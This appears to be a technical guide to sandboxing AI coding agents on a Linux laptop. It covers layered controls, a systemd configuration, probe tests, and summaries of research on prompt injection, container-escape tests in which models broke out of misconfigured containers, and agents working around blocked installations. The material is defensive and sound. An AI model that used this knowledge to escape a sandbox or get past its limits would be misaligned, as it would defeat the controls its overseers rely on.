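| P(O \| H, S) | The sandbox | 10% |
| P(N \| H, S, O) | Egress control | 20% |
| D | Minimal privileges | $500,000 under the developer's account, $5,000 under a dedicated one |

The four probabilities multiply to one in 50,000. The expected loss is therefore $10 per session under the developer's account and 10 cents under the dedicated account. Halving any one of the five values would halve the expected loss, so on these assumptions it makes sense to improve whichever control is cheapest to improve.

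An attacker who gets past a good injection filter is likely to be more skilled than average, and may also have a way around the network rules. Multiplying bypass rates measured separately for each control would therefore be a mistake. The rate for each later control has to be measured on attacks that beat the earlier ones, which is harder to do.

### When one cause defeats several controls

Sometimes a single event defeats several controls at once. Suppose that in one session in 5,000, the user pastes a hostile prompt and approves running its command outside the sandbox. The filter finds nothing suspicious because the instructions came from the user. The sandbox doesn't apply to the command, and neither do network rules that belong to the sandbox. If c is the probability of this event, the expected loss becomes:

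E′ = c · D + (1 − c) · E

With the same illustrative losses, the first part adds $100 under the developer's account. The shared cause is rare, but it now accounts for most of the loss:

| Assumption | Developer's account | Dedicated account |
|---|---|---|
| The four steps described above are the only route | $10 | $0.10 |
| One session in 5,000 also has the shared cause | $110 | $1.10 |
| In a tenth of those sessions, the command also takes control of the kernel | $110 | $11 |

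A filter ten times better would reduce the $110 only to $101, because the filter doesn't address the shared cause. Moving to the dedicated account reduces the $110 by 99%. In the last row, the reduction is only 90%, because code that controls the kernel can read the developer's files from any account on the laptop. Minimal privileges can also share a cause of failure with the other controls.

Safeguards can interfere with each other. In Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1, a classifier that watches for dangerous cybersecurity requests apparently made attacks more likely to succeed, because it sent the requests it flagged to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tests triggered the classifier often. With the stronger version of Shade, every successful attack on the system without probes came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

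Developers can make controls less likely to fail together by enforcing them in different places, for example with a firewall rule for the agent's account, a proxy outside its virtual machine and narrow permissions at the cloud provider.

### The four controls compared

Minimal privileges don't stop an agent from misusing the access its task requires. Backups and version control help recover deleted files, but an email can't be taken back once someone has read it. When an action can't be undone, filtering and a person's approval may be the only controls that can prevent the damage.

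| Scenario | Injection filtering | Egress control | Pinning | Minimal privileges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A new package release contains code that steals keys | Little help, because the code doesn't need to persuade the model | Blocks uploads to unapproved destinations | Prevents installation if the project has pinned an earlier release | Keep the developer's keys unreadable |
| A README contains hidden instructions to steal data | Usually stops the attack | Blocks uploads to unapproved destinations | No help if the instructions were there when someone pinned the file | Limit the theft to data the agent can read |
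| The user pastes a hostile prompt | Often finds nothing suspicious | Blocks unapproved destinations, if the rules cover the command | No help | Keep unrelated credentials unreadable |
| Code uploads files to an attacker's account on an approved service | May stop the instructions that start the upload | Helps only if it also checks the account or the action | No help | Limit the upload to files the agent can read |
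| A remote tool becomes hostile after approval | May catch hostile text in its results | No help while its address remains approved | Detects a changed definition, but not changed code | Limit the data the agent can send |
| The agent deletes or corrupts the project it is working on | May catch the action | No help | No help | No help if the task requires write access |
| The agent misuses an account it has permission to use | May catch the action | No help if the service is approved | No help | Limit the agent to permitted actions, but can't stop it from misusing them |
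| Code takes control of the laptop's kernel | May stop the attack earlier | Rules on the laptop fail, but rules elsewhere still work | May prevent the hostile code from arriving, but can also delay patches | Protect only secrets and services that the laptop can't access |

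## Setting up and testing a minimal context, and what it costs

Suppose the developer wants an agent to fix failing tests in a JavaScript project and upload the result to GitHub. The laptop runs Linux, and the developer has administrator access.

### Listing what the task needs

The developer starts with a list, and the agent gets nothing that isn't on it:

| The agent needs to | Permission |
|---|---|
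| Edit the project | Write access to its own copy |
| Run the tests | Node.js and npm, which it can run but not change |
| Install packages | The npm registry, through a supervisor |
| Call the model | The model service, through the supervisor |
| Upload its work | One branch of one GitHub project, through the supervisor |

*Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check such a list, built to find malicious instructions in the files that guide coding agents on a project. A language model first turns a file's instructions into a list of permissions. Aletheia then runs the task with all of them, and again with one removed. If the results pass the same tests both times, the task didn't need that permission. In the paper's example, the developer asks the agent to rename a function, but the file contains an instruction to upload an archive to another machine. Renaming the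 function doesn't require network access, so the upload looks suspicious. Aletheia caught all 314 attack files in the evaluation and wrongly flagged 3 of 85 harmless ones, at an average cost of 22 cents per file.

A developer can do the same by hand, but the result depends on how thorough the tests are. If no test checks that the branch reached GitHub, the upload permission will look unnecessary. Removing one permission at a time can also mislead when two permissions can replace each other. If the list includes two package mirrors, the task still succeeds when either one is removed but fails when both are.

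### Building the configuration

On most Linux distributions, a program called systemd starts background services. It can apply most of the limits before the agent's first process runs, and every process the agent starts inherits them.

1. Create an account called `agent` with a locked password, no `sudo` rights and no supplementary groups. The developer's private files now belong to a different account, so the kernel refuses to open them.
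2. Clone the project into `/srv/agent/project` and make the agent the owner of the copy. A clone contains only committed files, so an uncommitted `.env` file stays behind. The setup in *Steerability via constraints* is similar: the agent clones from a read-only mount of the original project and has no writable path back to it.
3. Start the harness as a service instead of from a terminal. A service gets only a few standard environment variables, so it doesn't inherit the tokens in the developer's terminal.
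4. Empty the capability bounding set and set `no_new_privs`. A flaw in a setuid program such as `sudo` then can't make the agent root.
5. Apply the file and system-call rules to the whole service. Hooks and local tools that the harness starts then follow the same rules as the agent's shell commands.
6. Hide the folder `/run`, where Linux services keep most of their sockets, including Docker's and those of the developer's login session. A separate network namespace also cuts off services that listen on the laptop's ports.
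7. Make one socket available again, the supervisor's. The supervisor runs under a third account and holds the model key and the GitHub token. It forwards only the kinds of request on the list.

In systemd's format, the settings for steps 3 to 7 could look like this:

```
[Service]
User=agent
WorkingDirectory=/srv/agent/project
ExecStart=/usr/local/bin/start-agent

# Files: read-only system, hidden home folders
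ProtectSystem=strict
ReadWritePaths=/srv/agent
ProtectHome=yes
PrivateTmp=yes
ProtectProc=invisible

# Privileges and system calls
CapabilityBoundingSet=
NoNewPrivileges=yes
RestrictNamespaces=yes
SystemCallFilter=@system-service

# Only the supervisor's socket, and no network
TemporaryFileSystem=/run:ro
BindReadOnlyPaths=/run/agent-proxy
PrivateNetwork=yes
```

The script `start-agent` starts the harness and a small relay. Many programs can use a proxy only through a network port, so the relay passes traffic from a local port to the supervisor's socket, as Anthropic suggests for containers without a network. Root owns the script and the service file, so the agent can't edit either.

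Some of these settings will need adjusting. `RestrictNamespaces` prevents bubblewrap from working, so Claude Code's own command sandbox won't start. The developer can allow user namespaces, which exposes more of the kernel, or use a command sandbox based on Landlock, which doesn't need them. The system-call filter may also block a debugger.

To protect against kernel flaws as well, the developer can run the same service inside a virtual machine that contains no secrets.

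*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) describes Boundary-Bench, a comparable setup for testing coding agents. Its strictest level also uses a dedicated account, read-only system folders, an empty bounding set and `no_new_privs`. It keeps the network, but a firewall rule forces all traffic from the agent's account through a proxy with 205 approved domains. Files stay readable because the file rules are meant to prevent tampering, so a developer who copies this setup should also hide the home folders.

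### Testing with the sandbox switched off

If the agent's command sandbox refuses to open a key file, the developer learns nothing about the account behind it. Testing the account means switching that sandbox off and making the same request again. The developer can run harmless probes twice, once in a plain shell under the agent's account and once with the service settings added:

| Probe | Account alone | With the service settings |
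|---|---|---|
| Read a marker file in the developer's home folder | Refused, if the folder is closed to other accounts | Refused |
| Create a file in `/etc` | Refused | Refused |
| Connect to Docker's socket | Refused | Refused |
| Run a command as root through `sudo` | Refused | Refused |
| Connect to a test server that the developer started on the laptop | Allowed | Refused |
| Connect directly to a public website | Allowed | Refused |
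| Ask the supervisor for an unapproved website | Refused | Refused |
| Run the project's tests | Allowed | Allowed |

The two columns show which limits depend on the service file alone. If someone deletes the line `PrivateNetwork=yes`, nothing else in this setup stops the agent from contacting any website. A firewall rule for the agent's account would add a second limit.

The developer should also confirm that the marker file opens under their own account, because a mistyped path would also make the open fail. It is better to check `no_new_privs` and the bounding set directly in the kernel's `/proc/self/status` file, where `NoNewPrivs` should be 1 and `CapBnd` should be all zeros.

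Boundary-Bench runs three kinds of probe before each agent starts. Direct probes try a forbidden action. Adversarial probes try it indirectly, for example from a child process or a nested shell. The third kind checks that permitted actions still work, since a sandbox that blocks every action would pass the other probes. If a required probe gives the wrong result, Boundary-Bench discards the sandbox and doesn't start the agent.

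A developer can put similar probes in `start-agent`, so that they run with the service settings at the start of every session. The account-only probes need repeating after any change to the account's groups, the shared folders, the harness or the operating system, because even one new group membership can give the agent root access without any other visible change.

### Escape's test with a $2 budget

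Fixed probes cover only the requests that somebody thought of, and an agent told to break out may think of others. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), a sponsored article by a researcher at the security firm Escape, describes a test that used such agents. Escape put four Claude models in eleven containers and asked them to read a file on the host. Nine containers had a configuration mistake and two were hardened, one of them with gVisor. Escape did 63 runs, with a limit of $2 per attempt.

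The three stronger models escaped from eight of the nine misconfigured containers, and one of them, Opus 5.5, also escaped from the ninth. The cheapest model, Haiku, escaped from five. No model escaped from either hardened container in any run.

The successes are more useful to a developer than the failures. On the five easiest containers, Haiku needed less than 30 cents and four minutes, so those mistakes are cheap for any attacker to exploit. A developer could test a new configuration this way for a few dollars.

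The run counts suggest that only about twelve attempts targeted the hardened containers. Even if those attempts were independent and each had a 22% chance of success, all twelve would still fail about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so twelve failures don't rule out a fairly high success rate. The true rate is probably much lower, because escaping from a well-configured container usually requires a software flaw, but this test can't establish that.

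A larger budget could also change the result. DIGIT reports that models in a study by the UK's AI Security Institute were more likely to escape from containers when given more computing power. None solved the hardest scenarios, but the models DIGIT names, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, are no longer the strongest available. The agent that Trail of Bits tested worked on its own for hours and escaped from a virtual machine three times. Escape's result therefore supports fixing configuration mistakes first, but it is weak evidence about an attacker willing to spend thousands of dollars.

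### Tasks that need more privilege

Davidovich and colleagues measured how much work agents still finish under tighter limits. They ran 12 models on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, with three attempts per task at each of three levels of restriction. At the open level, the agent ran as root with unrestricted network access. The middle level removed only root access, and the strictest level added the file, network and privilege limits described above.

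Seven tasks became impossible at the strictest level. Six of them required writing to a protected system folder, and one required a file from Hugging Face, which wasn't an approved site. On the other 82 tasks, the runs ended as follows:

| Outcome | Open | Without root | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
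| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Most of the drop in success came from removing root access. Few developers run an agent as root on their own laptop, so most would already have some of this drop. The remaining limits lowered success by only another 1.8 points, although they blocked access to far more of the machine.

The loss was also concentrated in tasks whose original solution failed under the strictest policy. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked, and success fell only slightly, from 73.8% to 71.8%. For the other 32, Davidovich and colleagues had to write a new solution that complied with the policy. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the average cost rose to about 2.6 times what it had been. A team can therefore predict where a policy will cause trouble by running its existing build and test scripts under the policy before involving an agent.

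Much of the extra cost came from agents building workarounds. In the two tasks that the researchers examined most closely, when an installation was blocked, the agent usually built the tools from source or found substitute data. In another task, agents got nearly all the answers right but failed some of the checks because they had installed a statistics package where only their own script could find it.

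Installing the necessary tools in advance should avoid many of these problems, and telling the agent about the limits might too, because Boundary-Bench deliberately left agents to discover them through error messages. At the strictest level, a third of the runs with complete records hit at least one limit. Those that hit the network limit did so about ten times on average, which suggests that agents often kept trying something that could never work.

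The effect varied between models, so the best model for an unrestricted machine may not be the best for a restricted one. Across all 89 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell by 18.3 points and its costs rose by 21%. Grok 4.5's success rate fell by 7.1 points, but its costs rose by 167%.

Process rules and separate virtual machines add fairly little running time. Sandlock adds milliseconds per command, and Airlock made whole tasks about 7% slower. According to Anthropic, gVisor hardly affects pure computation but can make programs that constantly open and close files 10 to 200 times slower. Installing JavaScript packages involves many small files, so a developer should time a real installation before choosing gVisor.

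### Weak platform support and hidden activity

The service file above works only on Linux. On a Mac, the developer would need either a separate account and a Seatbelt profile, or a Linux virtual machine. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, found in July 2026 that process sandboxing for agents was much more experimental on Windows than elsewhere and didn't seem to work without extra setup. Microsoft has since made its execution containers generally available, so sandboxing on Windows may have improved.

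Containers avoid some of these differences, but the developer has to move the whole development environment into them. Scott Logic reports that this ranges from fairly easy to not reasonably feasible, depending on the project. It also warns that, by default, Claude Code's sandboxed shell can read the disk and the harness's environment variables. Turning on the sandbox alone therefore protects much less than a developer might expect.

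Virtual machines cause a different problem for companies, because security software on the laptop can't monitor what happens inside them. Business customers' security teams asked about this when they evaluated Claude Cowork, and Anthropic advises other developers to prepare early for the same questions.

A company can install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but code that gains root there may be able to disable it. The supervisor's log is safer because the supervisor runs outside the virtual machine, but it records network requests and not what the agent does with files. A dedicated account on the laptop isolates the agent less, but the company's existing software can still monitor every process, and the separate user ID makes the agent's actions easy to distinguish from the developer's.

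### Approval prompts and switching protection off

Developers can also remove the limits when the limits interrupt their work too often. Claude Code originally asked for approval before writing files, running shell commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each prompt as they received more of them. Adding the process sandbox reduced prompts by 84%, because Claude could work inside the boundary without asking.

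Without the sandbox, users would refuse about seven of every 100 permission prompts. With it, 16 of those prompts remain, and at the same rate users would refuse about one. Claude would take the other six or so actions that users would have refused without asking them, which is an improvement only if the sandbox makes those actions harmless. Users may also read 16 prompts more carefully than 100, and so catch more of the dangerous ones.

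The 84% figure comes from a sandbox that lets commands read any file the account can read. A stricter sandbox would probably cause more failures or more prompts. With a dedicated account, the agent already can't access most of the files worth protecting, so the developer can let it do anything within its own folder. Anthropic makes the same argument for its Claude Code container, whose strict isolation is meant to let the agent run unattended.

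Experienced Claude Code users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to prefer watching the overall direction of the work to judging each command. Anthropic doubts that this approach will work as well when agents write more complicated commands or when one person supervises several agents.

For people who can't judge shell commands at all, Anthropic recommends that administrators set a boundary that is always on. A service file owned by root enforces such a boundary on a company laptop if the employee has no administrator rights. On a personal laptop, the developer can bypass the service's limits by starting the agent from a terminal, so the limits have to be comfortable enough that the developer rarely wants to.

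### Fixed limits and limits derived from the task

The configuration above suits one project, but it gives the agent the same permissions whether it is fixing a test or updating every dependency. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* argues that permissions should come from the developer's task, so that an agent allowed to fix a failing test isn't also allowed to change the system that builds and releases the software.

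*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) compared fixed limits for each department of an invented company with limits that a small language model predicted from each task. The company had 15 permissions, each weighted from 1 to 3 by risk, with a total weight of 31. For a task that needs only one permission of weight 2, ideal limits would remove the other 29 points, or about 94% of the exposure. The department limits removed 27.9% on average, and adding the predictions raised this to 84.4%.

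The small model also denied at least one permission that the task needed in 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary permission in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Neither model met Noyan's preset target of wrongly restricting fewer than 10% of tasks. A developer running the system on a laptop would have a strong reason to turn it off if one task in five failed.

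An agent left to choose its own tools may not pick the least powerful one for each step. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30% of the time. Having a model write the policy is also circular, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). If the model that needs permission also decides what to permit, a manipulated prompt can give it more authority.

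Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, avoid part of this problem by having a separate model write the policy before the agent starts. That model receives only the user's request and the tools' documentation, so hostile text in a web page or file can't influence it. The policy can also depend on what the agent has already done. For example, if the user asks the agent to refund the person who sent them money last week, the agent must first list the transactions. It may then send money only to someone on that list, and only the amount that person sent.

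The researchers assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and checked whether the policy would still permit the attack. Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks on the AgentDojo benchmark and 62–85% on Toolathlon, which has longer tasks. Agents completed almost as many tasks with a policy as without one.

Sapien doesn't check whether the user's request is safe, so a policy based on the pasted prompt in Anthropic's phishing exercise might well have allowed the theft. It also checks only tool calls, and a single call to a shell can start a program that does almost anything the account permits. Fixed operating-system limits are still needed as an outer boundary, and the task's policy narrows them further.

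AuthBench, the benchmark in *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026), gives a model a task and a terminal environment. The model must say which files the agent should be able to read, write or execute. A launcher could turn the answer into mounts and Landlock rules. But *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* points out that nobody has tested the existing runtime policy checks in software repositories, where documentation often contains real commands that the agent is supposed to run.

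For now, approved templates seem more practical for one developer. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists them as an alternative to policies written by the governed model. It also lists asking the user to approve each proposed policy, but that would add another prompt. On the Linux laptop, a template can be a service file with matching rules in the supervisor. The template for fixing tests could make the lockfile read-only and block the npm registry once the packages are installed. A template for updating dependencies would allow lockfile changes and registry access, but not uploads to GitHub.

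Switching templates in the middle of a session is harder. Christodorescu and colleagues note that after the agent has read untrusted content, the safe way to change its permissions is to clear its context and start again, which loses useful information. On Linux, the developer also has to start a new service to get a broader template, because a running process can't loosen its own kernel rules. If the harness then reloads the old conversation, any hostile instructions in it reach an agent with broader permissions than before.
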